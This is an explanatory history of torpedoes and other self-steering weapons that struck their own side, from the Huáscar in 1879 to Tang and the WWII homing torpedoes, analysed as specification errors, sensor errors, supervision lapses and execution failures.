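# When Automated Weapons Struck Their Own Side: A History of Specification Errors and Their Lessons for AI

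## What it means for a weapon to strike its own side

On 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a crippled Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo swung left into a tight circle and sank Tang about twenty seconds later, according to the US Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*.

Ordinary friendly fire begins with a person aiming at the wrong target. Tang's crew aimed at the right target, and their accident belongs to a smaller class in which a weapon that steers or fires itself hits the people who launched it or their allies. *Part One* of Milford's history of US Navy torpedoes called torpedoes "the first guided missiles", so navies were the first to face this problem. The known cases start in 1879 and continue into the 2020s, and involve torpedoes, missiles, guided bombs, and the automatic guns and missile batteries that defend ships and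 bases.

A weapon strikes its own side when it hits its own launcher, its own forces or an ally. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in American service, uses a broader term, "unintended engagement", for force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Mistakenly shooting down an airliner carrying foreign civilians would be an unintended engagement, but not a strike on the weapon's own side. A defensive missile that fails to stop an incoming attack falls outside both terms, even if people die as a result.

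### How a weapon follows a target with nobody steering

The simplest self-steering torpedo cannot sense its target. The crew works out where the enemy ship will be, sets a bearing and fires. A gyroscope then steers the torpedo. It turns until it reaches the set bearing, straightens, and runs toward the target (Amusing Planet, 2019). If it fails to straighten, it makes a circular run back toward its launcher.

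A homing weapon has a seeker, the part that detects a signal from the target and steers toward it. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, on the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, describes the seeker in the Mk 24, an American torpedo that aircraft dropped on submarines from 1943. It had four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked sound from the far side, so a noise to the right produced a stronger signal in the right hydrophone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and moved the rudder toward the stronger side, by an amount proportional to the difference. A second circuit did the same for up and down. Neither circuit had any way to represent that a sound came from a submarine, or that the submarine was an enemy.

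Automatic defences work from a radar track. A computer compares the track's properties, such as speed and heading, with stored engagement criteria, and if they match it treats the object as a target. Depending on the mode, the system then fires, or waits for a person to approve, or fires unless a person objects. Most such systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which they send a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically.

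Other weapons steer to coordinates that a person has programmed, regardless of what is there. The Council on Foreign Relations does not class "fire-and-forget" smart bombs as autonomous weapons because they do not select their targets independently.

The Pentagon draws its line in a similar place. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive classes a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are inside the "seeker's acquisition basket", the region the seeker covers when it switches on. The label therefore depends on how people use the missile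 as well as on how it works. These definitions date from January 2023, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### Objective, proxy, assumption and constraint

A weapon's objective is the rule by which it selects and pursues a target. For the Mk 24, the rule was roughly "steer toward the stronger sound". The Navy wanted to sink enemy submarines, but no circuit in 1943 could tell whether a submarine was an enemy. The designers therefore used a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the thing a designer cares about. Their proxy was sound that a hydrophone could measure, mainly the noise of bubbles forming and collapsing around a ship's propellers.

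A proxy works only under some assumption, in this case that the strongest propeller noise within range would come from an enemy. A weapon can depend on an assumption that nobody has written down, and the dependence goes unnoticed until the assumption fails.

A constraint forbids an action regardless of the objective. When a Mk 24 torpedo rose above a depth of about 40 feet, its depth control took over again, so it could not climb to a ship on the surface. The Naval Submarine League history lists other constraints: floor switches that protected a submerged submarine from its own torpedoes, devices against circular runs, and straight enabling runs, in which homing stays off for the first stretch of the course. Allied aircrews also followed a rule not to drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines.

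Constraints that protect friendly forces can also make a weapon less effective against the enemy. The 40-foot ceiling that protected friendly ships also protected any German submarine that stayed on the surface. The ceiling also relied on the assumption that friendly vessels would be above it, so it did not protect a friendly submarine below. The Pentagon openly accepts this kind of trade-off between safety and effectiveness, and its directive explains that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

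### A torpedo that steers to the loudest sound

An example with invented figures shows how these pieces can combine badly. Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo whose whole objective is to steer toward the loudest sound it receives. Suppose also that sound fades with distance by a simple rule:

received level = source level − 20 × log10(distance in metres)

Levels are in decibels (dB), and under this rule the level falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The enemy ship's level is 150 dB, and it lies 2,000 m from the torpedo. The launching submarine is much quieter, at 140 dB, but the torpedo has travelled only 500 m when its homing switches on.

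- Enemy: 150 − 20 × log10(2,000) = 150 − 66 = about 84 dB
- Launching submarine: 140 − 20 × log10(500) = 140 − 54 = about 86 dB

The torpedo turns round and heads for the submarine that fired it. Every part works correctly, including the hydrophones that measure both sounds and the rudder that follows the rule. The designer had the loudest ship in mind, but the rule uses the loudest sound at the torpedo, which also depends on distance. If the enemy is 10 dB louder at the source, the two sounds are equal at the torpedo when the enemy is about 3.2 times as far away as the launcher (10 to the power 10/20). Beyond that ratio the launcher sounds louder, and in the example the ratio is 4.

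An enabling run, the distance a torpedo travels before it starts homing, can keep it from turning back without changing its objective. Suppose the submarine, the torpedo and the enemy lie in a straight line, with 2,500 m between the two vessels. Their sounds reach the torpedo with equal strength about 600 m from the submarine, and a torpedo that starts homing before that point turns back. If homing stays off for the first 1,000 m, the enemy is 1,500 m away when the seeker switches on, but its sound is stronger by about 6 dB, so the torpedo continues toward it.

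A floor switch instead keeps the torpedo from diving below a set depth. Suppose the submarine is at 60 m and the torpedo cannot dive below 30 m. The submarine is still the louder source, so the torpedo may turn back toward it, but it passes above the submarine.

A quieter submarine would also solve the problem without any change to the torpedo. At 130 dB, the submarine would produce only 76 dB at the torpedo, and the assumption behind the proxy would be true again. A captain may be able to achieve part of this reduction by slowing down, because a submarine's noise depends on its speed and depth, as NavWeaps explains. A cut of 3 dB would be just enough if homing began at 500 m, but too little if it began at 400 m.

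| Version (invented figures) | Enemy's sound at torpedo | Launcher's sound at torpedo | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 84 dB | 86 dB | Turns back and hits launcher |
| Homing off for first 1,000 m | 86 dB | 80 dB | Goes to enemy |
| Floor at 30 m, launcher at 60 m | 84 dB | 86 dB | May turn back, passes above launcher |
| Launcher quieter by 10 dB | 84 dB | 76 dB | Goes to enemy |

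### Four causes

The torpedo without a constraint has a specification error, which is a fault in the objective, its constraints or its assumptions. Such a fault leads the weapon to select a friendly target even when it follows its rule exactly and its readings are correct.

Small changes to the same example produce the other causes. In the version with the 1,000 m enabling run, the rule gives the right answer. But if the amplifier for the hydrophone facing the enemy loses 10 dB, the enemy registers at 76 dB against the submarine's 80, and the torpedo turns back. This is a sensor error, a false or missing reading that causes a sound rule to select a friendly target. According to the Naval Submarine League history, balancing the left and right amplifiers was hard enough that early systems switched a single amplifier back and forth between the two sides. A missing IFF reply from a friendly aircraft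 is also a sensor error.

A supervision lapse is a failure by people who had the authority, information and time to prevent the hit. If the captain knew that the torpedo was safe only while the submarine ran slowly, had time to slow down, and stayed at full speed, that was a lapse. The definition is deliberately strict, so an operator with a few seconds to act and a screen that wrongly shows an incoming missile may make a fatal choice without a lapse.

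In an execution failure, the rule is sound and the readings are accurate, but a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a jammed rudder, stops the weapon from following its rule.

Arguments about automated weapons usually consider only bad goals, bad data and inattentive operators. All three concern the decision about what to attack or whether to stop. A mechanical fault such as a jammed rudder does its damage after that decision, and it tends to be left out because it looks like ordinary engineering trouble. Yet the sinking of the submarine Tang by its own torpedo fits only this category. The crew had lined up the submarine so that the torpedo needed only to run straight ahead. Shortly before, they had inspected the gyros of their last two torpedoes and seen the steering move freely. The Navy called the failure a malfunction but did not name the part. Even if it was the gyro, the failure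 was closer to a jammed rudder than to a sensor error, because the gyro in such a torpedo only holds a course and supplies no information about who is a target.

Investigators can also leave specification errors off the list when they define failure too narrowly. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that people typically say software failed only when it does not meet its performance requirements. By that standard, the torpedo that homed on the loudest sound did not fail. The study's example is the destroyer John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017. The Navy blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly, though later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Pentagon's own definition of failure is broader. It covers a system that cannot perform "as intended or designed", and a weapon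 with a specification error performs as designed but not as intended.

### The counterfactual test

An investigator can assign a cause by asking which single correction (to the rule, the reading, the supervision or the part) would have kept the weapon from striking its own side if everything else had stayed the same.

The test is good at ruling causes out. In the loudest-sound example, neither better hydrophones nor a better rudder would have changed the outcome. The test is much worse at identifying a single cause, because several different repairs would often have prevented the same hit. Either an enabling run or a captain who slowed down would have saved the submarine. Real accidents are no simpler. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, attributed the US Army's two shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003 to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

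The test is also biased toward finding specification errors. One more constraint would have prevented almost any accident, so an investigator who asks only about repairs will find these errors everywhere. For example, working steering would have saved the submarine Tang, but so would a device to stop circular runs, which the Navy's ordnance bureau was developing, according to the Navy's report. To avoid this bias, the investigator should also ask whether the rule, followed exactly on true readings, led to a friendly target, as the definition requires. Tang's torpedo was not following its rule when it hit the submarine, so the hit was an execution failure, even though a constraint could have prevented it. The loudest-sound torpedo's rule did lead it to a friendly target, which makes that case a specification error.

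Repairs can also address different levels of cause. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, separates the technical cause of an accident, such as the flawed O-ring design in the space shuttle Challenger, from the systemic factors that explain why people made the error and left it in place. *Machine Failing* gives a military case, although not one of a weapon striking its own side. In 1991 an American Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long. Installing the patch would have fixed the fault, and restarting the computer would have cleared it temporarily. *Machine Failing* finds a deeper cause in the distance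 between the contractor's programmers and the soldiers who used the system. One rival school of accident research holds that complex, tightly linked systems will inevitably have accidents, and another emphasizes experienced crews and a strong safety culture. People who agree on every fact of an accident can therefore still disagree about its cause.

The hardest cases are those in which a weapon depends on its crew to keep an assumption true, as do the homing munitions that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. If a seeker switches on while its own ship is in the area it searches, an investigator could blame either the targeting rule for requiring so much care or the crew for not taking it. Either a different rule or a more careful crew would have prevented the accident, so choosing between the two explanations requires evidence about what the designers told the crew and how much time the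 crew had.

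## Torpedoes that turned back on the ship that fired them, 1879–1945

### Huáscar at Antofagasta, 1879

In the earliest known case, people were still steering the torpedo when it came back. Before dawn on 25 August 1879, during Chile's war with Peru and Bolivia, the Peruvian ironclad Huáscar entered the harbour of Antofagasta and launched a torpedo at the Chilean corvette Abtao from 300 to 400 metres. A line got tangled in the torpedo's propeller, and the current carried it back toward Huáscar. Second Lieutenant Fermín Diez Canseco reportedly jumped overboard and pushed it off course, and two of his shipmates went out in a boat to collect it.

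Sources disagree on the date and on what went wrong. *Steered Torpedo by Hand*, a later American retelling in the New Orleans Times-Democrat, gives the date as 23 July and attributes the torpedo's coming straight back at the ship to a fault. The July date is almost certainly wrong. Fernández Larrain (1979), in *Chile y Grau en el recuerdo y en la historia*, records that Huáscar captured the Chilean transport Rímac that morning. He also quotes the diary of Víctor Körner, who woke at Antofagasta on 25 August to find Huáscar lying off the bay. The entry supports the August date but doesn't mention a torpedo. Huáscar fought a larger action at Antofagasta on 28 August, but according to Revista de Marina's *Combate de Antofagasta* (1979), the Chileans first sighted smoke at 11:45 in the morning, which does not fit an attack in the dark. Huáscar had also handed its torpedoes to another ship by then.

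The officer's swim is harder to check. The story was in print in New Zealand by January 1880, so it wasn't invented decades later, but in that version the torpedo turned round under its own power. A swimmer could plausibly push aside a drifting torpedo, but diverting one with its engine running would be much harder. If the swim happened, the fouled propeller is the more likely explanation for the torpedo's return.

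Huáscar's weapon was a Lay torpedo. *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development* (Jolie, 1978) describes it as a surface craft with an engine powered by carbonic acid gas. An operator started, stopped and steered it through two cables that it trailed. Huáscar carried two engineers for the job, one Peruvian and one American. The torpedo drove itself but did not steer itself or select a target, so it is best treated as a forerunner of the later cases. The accident was an execution failure, because the fouled propeller kept the torpedo from following its operators' commands. They could still have stopped the engine, but that would not have helped against a current.

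### How a gyroscope steers a torpedo

The Whitehead torpedo, which most major navies adopted, had no operator once it left the ship. Jolie reprints a British critique from 1889 that listed its defects, including "Loss of Control after Discharge" and a course that was sometimes "very erratic".

The eventual remedy was the gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel that keeps pointing in one direction while the torpedo turns around it. The Howell torpedo, an American rival to the Whitehead that ran on the energy of a heavy flywheel, already had a similar advantage. Milford's *Torpedoes Through the Thirties* counts good course-keeping among its main virtues. In 1894 the Austrian Ludwig Obry patented a gyroscope specifically for steering torpedoes. At first it only held a torpedo on the line of its tube, so a captain had to aim the tube or the whole ship.

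About 1910 the US Navy adopted "curved fire", in which the crew sets the gyroscope to a course different from the tube's. This suited vessels with fixed tubes, which no longer had to turn before they fired. Suppose that a submarine is heading north and its crew wants the torpedo to run north-east, a turn of 45 degrees to the right:

1. The torpedo leaves the tube and runs straight north for a short distance, to clear the submarine.
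2. The steering gear registers a difference of 45 degrees between the torpedo's heading and the set course, and moves the rudder to the right.
3. The difference shrinks as the torpedo turns. When it reaches zero, the rudder comes back and the torpedo straightens.
4. The torpedo runs north-east, and the gear corrects small deviations to either side in the same way.

If the third step fails, the rudder stays over and the torpedo keeps turning. Halfway round the circle, it is running in the opposite direction, one turning diameter to the side of where the turn began. After a full circle, it is back where the turn began, and the submarine may still be there. A jammed rudder can cause this, and so can a gyroscope that stops or topples, because the steering gear then has no fixed direction to compare with the torpedo's heading. A torpedo set to an angle of zero makes no deliberate turn, but it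 can still circle if its rudder moves over on its own.

### HMS Trinidad, March 1942

A torpedo can hit the ship that fired it without circling. In March 1942 the British cruiser Trinidad was escorting the Arctic convoy PQ 13 when it met German destroyers. Trinidad damaged one and then fired torpedoes. One torpedo ran far below its expected speed of 46 knots and hit Trinidad as the ship zigzagged across its path. The explosion killed 32 men.

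Trinidad could make about 32 knots, so a torpedo that lost 30 per cent of its speed would have been no faster than the ship. An officer who zigzags after firing assumes that the torpedoes are already well ahead, and normally they are. Here a fault in the torpedo made that assumption wrong, so the case is an execution failure. The icy water may have caused the fault, but that is conjecture. The case would still be an execution failure if the cold had affected the steering instead of the speed. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone on the bridge knew about the slow torpedo in time, so there is no evidence of a supervision lapse.

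Trinidad reached Murmansk and, after partial repairs, sailed for home in May with its speed reduced to 20 knots. A German bomb struck near the old damage and started a serious fire, and the British scuttled the ship on 15 May. The torpedo had left Trinidad slower and weaker when the bombers attacked, though it did not sink the ship directly.

### Tullibee, March 1944

The American submarine Tullibee sank on 26 March 1944, and one man survived. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, attributes the loss to a circular run. A footnote in *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, an account in the Bureau of Ships' *Submarine Report* (1949), says only that "there is evidence to indicate" a circular run. But the same volume lists two submarines as sunk by their own malfunctioning torpedoes, and the second is evidently Tullibee.

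According to Cox, nobody knows which type of torpedo Tullibee fired. It may have been a Mark 14, the Navy's main submarine torpedo at the start of the war. Cox lists a tendency to run in circles as the Mark 14's fourth major flaw, after faults in its depth control and in both its magnetic and contact exploders, and says the Navy never completely solved the problem. He also writes that no American submarine is known to have been lost to a circling Mark 14, though Tullibee would be an exception if it fired one.

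Tullibee is probably another execution failure, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for Tang, whose crew saw the torpedo turn.

### Tang, October 1944

Tang's captain, Richard O'Kane, wrote his account from memory about a year after the sinking, once he was out of a Japanese prison camp. He relied on the eight other survivors for events inside the submarine. *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)* draws on his account and later interviews, so it has eyewitness evidence of the torpedo's path but no physical evidence from the torpedo.

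On the evening of 24 October, Tang's radar picked up a convoy of at least fourteen heavily loaded ships close to the Chinese coast. Tang attacked on the surface in the dark. It fired six torpedoes at three ships from 900 to 1,400 yards, then three more at a tanker and a transport from 600 to 700 yards. When Tang withdrew, the transport was still afloat but apparently stopped.

At 10,000 yards from the escorts, the crew stopped for about an hour to check the last two torpedoes. They drew both partly out of their tubes, ventilated the batteries, inspected the gyros and steering, and reloaded the torpedoes in two forward tubes. Tang approached the transport again, slowly enough to avoid detection by listening gear. Tang was moving at about six knots when it fired from roughly 900 yards, with the gyro angle set to zero.

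Tang's twenty-third torpedo ran straight, but the twenty-fourth turned sharply left as soon as it cleared the tube. It broke the surface early in the turn and porpoised through the rest. Its wake glowed, so men on the bridge could follow it through half a circle. Tang went to emergency speed and began to swing clear, but the torpedo struck the port side near the stern about twenty seconds after launch. Its warhead held 570 pounds of Torpex, equivalent to about 850 pounds of TNT, and probably destroyed at least 25 feet of the pressure hull.

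The stern sank to the bottom, 180 feet down, while the bow stayed above the surface. About 45 men gathered in the forward torpedo room. Thirteen are known to have left through the escape trunk, and five of them lived. Three men from the bridge and one from the conning tower also survived, for a total of nine of the 87 aboard. Japanese sailors picked up the nine survivors, who spent the rest of the war in prison camps, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Tang (SS-306)*. Cox dates the sinking to 25 October and the damage report dates it to 24 October, probably because the attack ran late into the night.

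The crew had good reason to trust the torpedo, an electric Mark 18. The first 23 torpedoes that Tang fired on this patrol had all run perfectly and scored 22 hits, according to a patrol report in the Naval Submarine League's *WW II Steam Torpedoes vs Electric*. The hour of checks also makes carelessness unlikely. The porpoising shows that something had disturbed the torpedo's depth-keeping as well as its steering, but it is not enough to identify the faulty part, because a violent turn could have upset the depth control. The men on the bridge knew what was happening and had the authority to act, but they had only twenty seconds, so this was not a lapse in supervision.

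### A safety device that measured distance run

Tang's warhead had a safety device that was supposed to keep it from exploding close to the submarine. As the torpedo moved forward, water turned a small impeller, which drove a set of gears. According to *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the gears armed the warhead after about 200 yards, or about 12 seconds at the rated speed of 29 knots. The arithmetic is:

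speed = 29 × 2,025 yards per hour = about 16.3 yards per second

time to arm = 200 ÷ 16.3 = about 12.3 seconds

distance run in 20 seconds = 20 × 16.3 = about 326 yards

The warhead therefore armed about eight seconds before the torpedo hit Tang. The arming device measured how far the torpedo had run through the water as a proxy for its distance from the submarine. The two distances are roughly the same only when the torpedo runs straight away from the submarine.

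Suppose that the torpedo turned at a constant rate and completed one full circle in twenty seconds. It would travel 326 yards, but the circle would be only 104 yards across, which was Tang's length.

| Time after launch (simple model) | Distance run | Angle turned | Distance from launching point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 82 yards | 90° | 73 yards |
| 10 seconds | 163 yards | 180° | 104 yards |
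| 12.3 seconds (warhead arms) | 200 yards | 221° | 97 yards |
| 15 seconds | 245 yards | 270° | 73 yards |
| 20 seconds (hit) | 326 yards | 360° | 0 yards |

In this model the torpedo never gets more than 104 yards from where it started. If the device had measured that distance, with the same 200-yard limit, the warhead would never have armed.

The torpedo's real path was surely less regular, but the model matches one detail in the damage report. At six knots Tang would have moved about 68 yards in twenty seconds, so a torpedo that returned to its launching point would have hit about two-thirds of the way from bow to stern. A faster submarine would have been hit farther aft, and the Navy concluded that Tang's evasive manoeuvre did no more than move the point of impact aft. To get its whole length past the launching point in that time, Tang would have had to speed up from six knots enough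 to average a little over nine.

A longer arming distance would have helped somewhat. With a setting of 350 yards, the torpedo in the model hits Tang before its warhead is armed. That setting would have had little drawback that night, because Tang fired none of its torpedoes from closer than 600 yards. But a torpedo would still have come back armed if its circle was more than about 111 yards across. At the actual setting of 200 yards, the limit was about 64 yards.

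The arming rule did not steer the torpedo toward Tang, so the case remains an execution failure. But the rule had a specification weakness because it assumed the torpedo was moving away, which a steering failure makes false. The device could protect the crew from an explosion just outside the tube, but not from a circling torpedo that had already run 200 yards.

### How many torpedoes circled

The two losses came in a war in which American submarines made 1,682 war patrols and 52 submarines were lost from all causes, according to the Bureau of Ships. The Bureau also listed 110 cases in which submarines survived damage, and attributed one to the submarine's "own torpedo".

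Two is probably a minimum. The Bureau was not certain how 36 of the lost submarines sank. It could suggest a probable or possible cause for 30, usually depth charges or bombs, but had no explanation for the other six. If a submarine sank itself far from home and nobody survived, the Navy had little chance of finding out. Tullibee's loss might also have gone unexplained if its one survivor had died.

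Circular runs that missed are even harder to count, because they left no damage. In one patrol report reproduced by the Naval Submarine League, the whole crew of Guardfish heard one of their own torpedoes pass along the starboard side and cross over the submarine. It was a Mark 23, a version of the Mark 14 without the low-speed setting, and the crew concluded that it had made a circular run. The torpedo could pass over Guardfish because the submarine was submerged, but Tang was on the surface and had no such separation in depth.

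Some accounts put the number of circular runs on American submarines at about 30, but the origin of that figure is unclear. Cox gives no total, and the Bureau's statistics count losses and damage rather than circular runs. The firmly documented record is much smaller: Tang, probably Tullibee, and individual reports such as Guardfish's. The true number may well be 30 or more, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate without a list of patrol reports to support it.

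The Navy's prewar testing could not have supplied a reliable rate either. Torpedoes were expensive and scarce, and Cox writes that the Navy never tested production torpedoes against an actual target. It used exercise warheads and counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship. When captains began to report failures in combat, the Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the captains.

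### Anti-circular-run devices

An anti-circular-run device can stop a torpedo's motor or keep its warhead from arming once the torpedo has turned more than a set angle. This works because a torpedo cannot come back to its launcher without reversing direction. In the simple model, Tang's torpedo has turned 180 degrees after ten seconds, about two seconds before its warhead arms. A limit of 180 degrees or less would have made it harmless in time if the device had acted at once.

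The limit must be wide enough to allow any turn that a crew might set deliberately. The device also needs a reliable heading. If it takes its heading from the steering gyroscope, it can detect a jammed rudder, but it may not register a turn when the gyroscope itself has failed. A second gyroscope would solve that problem but would add another delicate part. Nobody knows which part failed in Tang's torpedo, so nobody can be sure that the version with one gyroscope would have saved the submarine.

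Tang's Mark 18 torpedo had no device to prevent its circular run, though some torpedoes that steered toward sound did. The Navy was still working on one in January 1949, more than four years after the sinking, according to *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*.

The Navy did not explain there why the Mark 18 had gone to sea without one. Most likely, no suitable device was ready, and haste and cost may also have played a part. The Navy modelled the Mark 18 on a German electric torpedo captured in 1942 and had it in service by late 1943. The Naval Submarine League puts its cost at about $2,500, against more than $10,000 for a Mark 14, and its supply at 300 a month by late 1944. The Mark 18 also left no trail of bubbles for an enemy to follow back to the submarine, which in daylight attacks was a much more common danger than a circular run.

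## Torpedoes that steered toward sound, 1943–1968

Tang's torpedo turned back because of a malfunction, but a homing torpedo turns in normal operation and can return to its launcher even when everything works. American and German homing torpedoes both entered combat in 1943, and the two navies protected their own vessels from them in different ways.

### From hydrophone to rudder

A passive homing torpedo sends out no signal and steers by the noise of its target. The American Mark 24 moved its rudder in proportion to the difference between the signals from two hydrophones. The German T5, which U-boats carried mainly for use against convoy escorts, swung its rudder hard to one side or the other.

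The US Navy captured two T5s aboard U-505 in June 1944. According to its wartime analysis, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, each had two hydrophones in the nose, with rubber horns that pointed them 30 degrees to either side. A single amplifier switched between them 108 times a second. The steering worked as follows:

1. A gyroscope holds the torpedo on the course that the crew has set.
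2. Noise from a ship off to the right produces a stronger signal in the right hydrophone. Between 20 and 125 degrees off the bow, the gap between the two signals is about 12 dB.
3. A gap of 2 or 3 dB is enough to throw the rudder hard right.
4. The torpedo swings past the ship's bearing, the left signal becomes the stronger, and the rudder goes hard left. The torpedo weaves toward the noise in this way until it hits.

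The circuit uses the difference between the signals because their absolute strength changes enormously as the torpedo closes in. It also responds best to a narrow band of frequencies, which serves as its test for a ship. In the American tests, the T5 was most sensitive at about 27.5 kHz. NavWeaps gives about 24.5 kHz, which it matches to the propeller noise of an escort moving at 10 to 18 knots. A higher frequency would have made the hydrophones more directional, but above about 40 kHz seawater absorbs enough sound to shorten the homing range.

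The Germans had tuned the T5 to home on ships moving within a certain range of speeds, but it could not distinguish an enemy's propeller from a friend's within that range. A surfaced U-boat could make about 17 knots, well inside the range. American engineers had the same problem in testing. Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer, writes in an article for the Naval Submarine League that an early Mark 24 headed for a distant fishing boat and disappeared. A fisherman found the torpedo on the bottom after the war, with its homing system still working.

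### Depth in place of identity

Milford writes in the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* that protecting the launcher and other friendly vessels was the major new safety requirement for these weapons. The American safeguards relied on depth, distance and orders to aircrews, and none could recognise a friendly vessel by its sound.

The Mark 24 needed its ceiling because it homed up and down as well as left and right. *Mine Mark 24* (Gardner, 1974) reports that Bell Laboratories first got sound control working both vertically and horizontally on 22 July 1942, off Connecticut. Milford puts the ceiling at a depth of about 40 feet, while WW2DB's *Mark XXIV Torpedo* gives 30, which would have left very little room under a large ship.

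American submarines fired 106 Mark 27 torpedoes at the escorts hunting them and scored 33 hits, which sank 24 ships. The Mark 27 was a Mark 24 with wooden rails to fit a larger tube. It homed by the same rule, but the enemy was now above and the friendly submarine below, so engineers replaced the ceiling that had kept the Mark 24 from rising too high with a floor that kept the Mark 27 from diving too deep. Both torpedoes used depth as a second proxy, this time for nationality. The floor did not protect a launching submarine that had to surface.

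A straight enabling run works at any depth. Engineers gave a later version of the Mark 27 a gyroscope so that it could make this run, but they had completed only six by the end of the war. The Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Navy Torpedoes* describes the post-war Mark 27 Mod 4, which could attack either surface ships or submerged submarines, as the crew chose. The straight run became much more important against submerged submarines, because depth no longer separated the target from the launcher. The torpedo ran straight toward a predicted meeting point and only then began to circle in search of a target.

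Aircrews also had a rule against dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface ships, but ships and aircraft could still attack in turn. In May 1943 a British Liberator damaged U-456 with a Mark 24, and the destroyer Opportune then went in to attack. The U-boat sank with all hands.

### Gylfe and Biter, November 1943

Opportune belonged to the group around the British escort carrier Biter, whose aircraft began carrying Mark 24s that autumn. On 10 November one of Biter's Swordfish biplanes lost engine power and ditched near convoy SC 146. The crash tore off the torpedo, which homed on the Norwegian tanker Gylfe and exploded against the hull. Gylfe had to turn back to Newfoundland. Six days later another Swordfish stalled while landing on Biter in a heavy swell and fell into the sea beside the stern. Its torpedo also broke loose and hit Biter's rudder.

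Both accounts come from the Royal Navy Research Archive's *A History of HMS BITER*. Milford writes only that a torpedo "chased" Biter, but the damage leaves little doubt that it hit. Biter handled almost normally at sea, then did not respond to the helm at low speed in the Clyde and nearly ran into the liner Queen Elizabeth. A diver found that almost two-thirds of the rudder was gone, and the carrier spent a month under repair. The evidence for Gylfe is weaker because it comes only from the archive's account. The tanker survived the war, according to Minnehallen's *MT Gylfe*, a page from a Norwegian seamen's memorial.

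The ceiling should have protected both ships. Biter's hull reached just over 26 feet below the surface, so a torpedo that hit the rudder was well above 40 feet. The crash may have damaged the depth control, which would make the hit an execution failure. But the hit could instead have resulted from a specification error. Milford says in one place that ceiling switches disabled homing, but in his fuller description of the Mark 24 he mentions only the depth gear taking over above the ceiling. If left-right homing kept working there, a torpedo that started at the surface could have turned toward a nearby propeller on its way down. The ceiling would then have protected ships only from torpedoes that climbed from below it.

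Biter could make 16 knots and the torpedo only about 12, so the torpedo probably hit within moments of the crash, while it was still shallow. This fits either explanation. The Gylfe case is harder to explain by a torpedo still on its way down, because that torpedo apparently had farther to travel and more time to reach its proper depth.

Nobody had broken the rule about working with surface ships, either, but the rule assumed that a torpedo enters the water only when a pilot releases it. A requirement to jettison unused torpedoes far from the convoy would have prevented the second accident, though it would have meant losing a scarce weapon each time. Biter's officers had six days to introduce this requirement, but only if they already knew what had hit Gylfe. The archive's history does not establish that they did, so there is no good case that supervision lapsed.

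Accidental release was evidently the weak point. Allied aircraft dropped 340 Mark 24s in 264 attacks, according to figures that NavWeaps reproduces from Milford. Both documented hits on friendly ships involved torpedoes from crashed aircraft, not ones dropped in attacks.

### What protected a U-boat from its own T5

The T5 made an enabling run before it began homing. American analysts calculated from a German firing table that this run was 500 metres, or 30 seconds. Those figures do not agree, because at 24.5 knots the T5 covered only about 380 metres in 30 seconds. That may be why other accounts put the run at 400 metres. In shots that followed the firing table, the target's propellers were also at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when homing switched on.

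The directional hydrophones gave more protection than the distance did. In the American measurements, the T5 was 42 dB less sensitive to sound from directly behind than to sound from its best angle. Suppose that homing switches on with the U-boat 500 metres behind and the target 200 metres away near that best angle. If sound fades by 6 dB for each doubling of distance, as the American analysts also assumed, then:

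launcher's disadvantage = 42 + 20 × log10(500 ÷ 200) = 42 + 8 = about 50 dB

The U-boat would have to be 50 dB louder than its target to attract the torpedo. The hypothetical torpedo that steered toward the loudest sound in any direction had no such safeguard.

All of this depends on the torpedo pointing away from the U-boat. Once it has turned round, the U-boat is in front, and the 42 dB reduction applies to any ship behind the torpedo instead. The T5 had two settings for when it could no longer detect a difference between its signals. One, for shots at a ship moving away, returned it to its original gyroscope course. The other, for shots from ahead of the target, kept it circling as tightly as it could.

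The Germans had good reason to make the torpedo circle, since most torpedoes fired from ahead would miss on the first pass, and one that straightened out would never find the ship again. The American analysts also thought that a brief rise in noise could start the circling early, before the torpedo had picked up the ship steadily. They considered this acceptable for the attack, because the ship was likely to come closer anyway. It was riskier for the U-boat, because a circling T5 pointed its sound-sensitive nose in every direction in turn, including back at the boat that had fired it, even when every part worked.

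### A safeguard that the crew had to supply

German headquarters addressed the remaining danger through orders to crews. On 26 January 1944 it told boats that crash-dived after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube to reach 30 metres "not in 60 seconds, but as quickly as possible". *The Fate Of The U-869 Reexamined, Part III* (Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga, 2009) reproduces the order. Popular accounts usually say that the boat had to go to 60 metres and fall completely silent. Perhaps the 60 seconds became 60 metres in the retelling. But Robert Coppock, a U-boat expert at the British Ministry of Defence, told the three divers that headquarters had issued such warnings twice, so the deeper figure may come from a different order.

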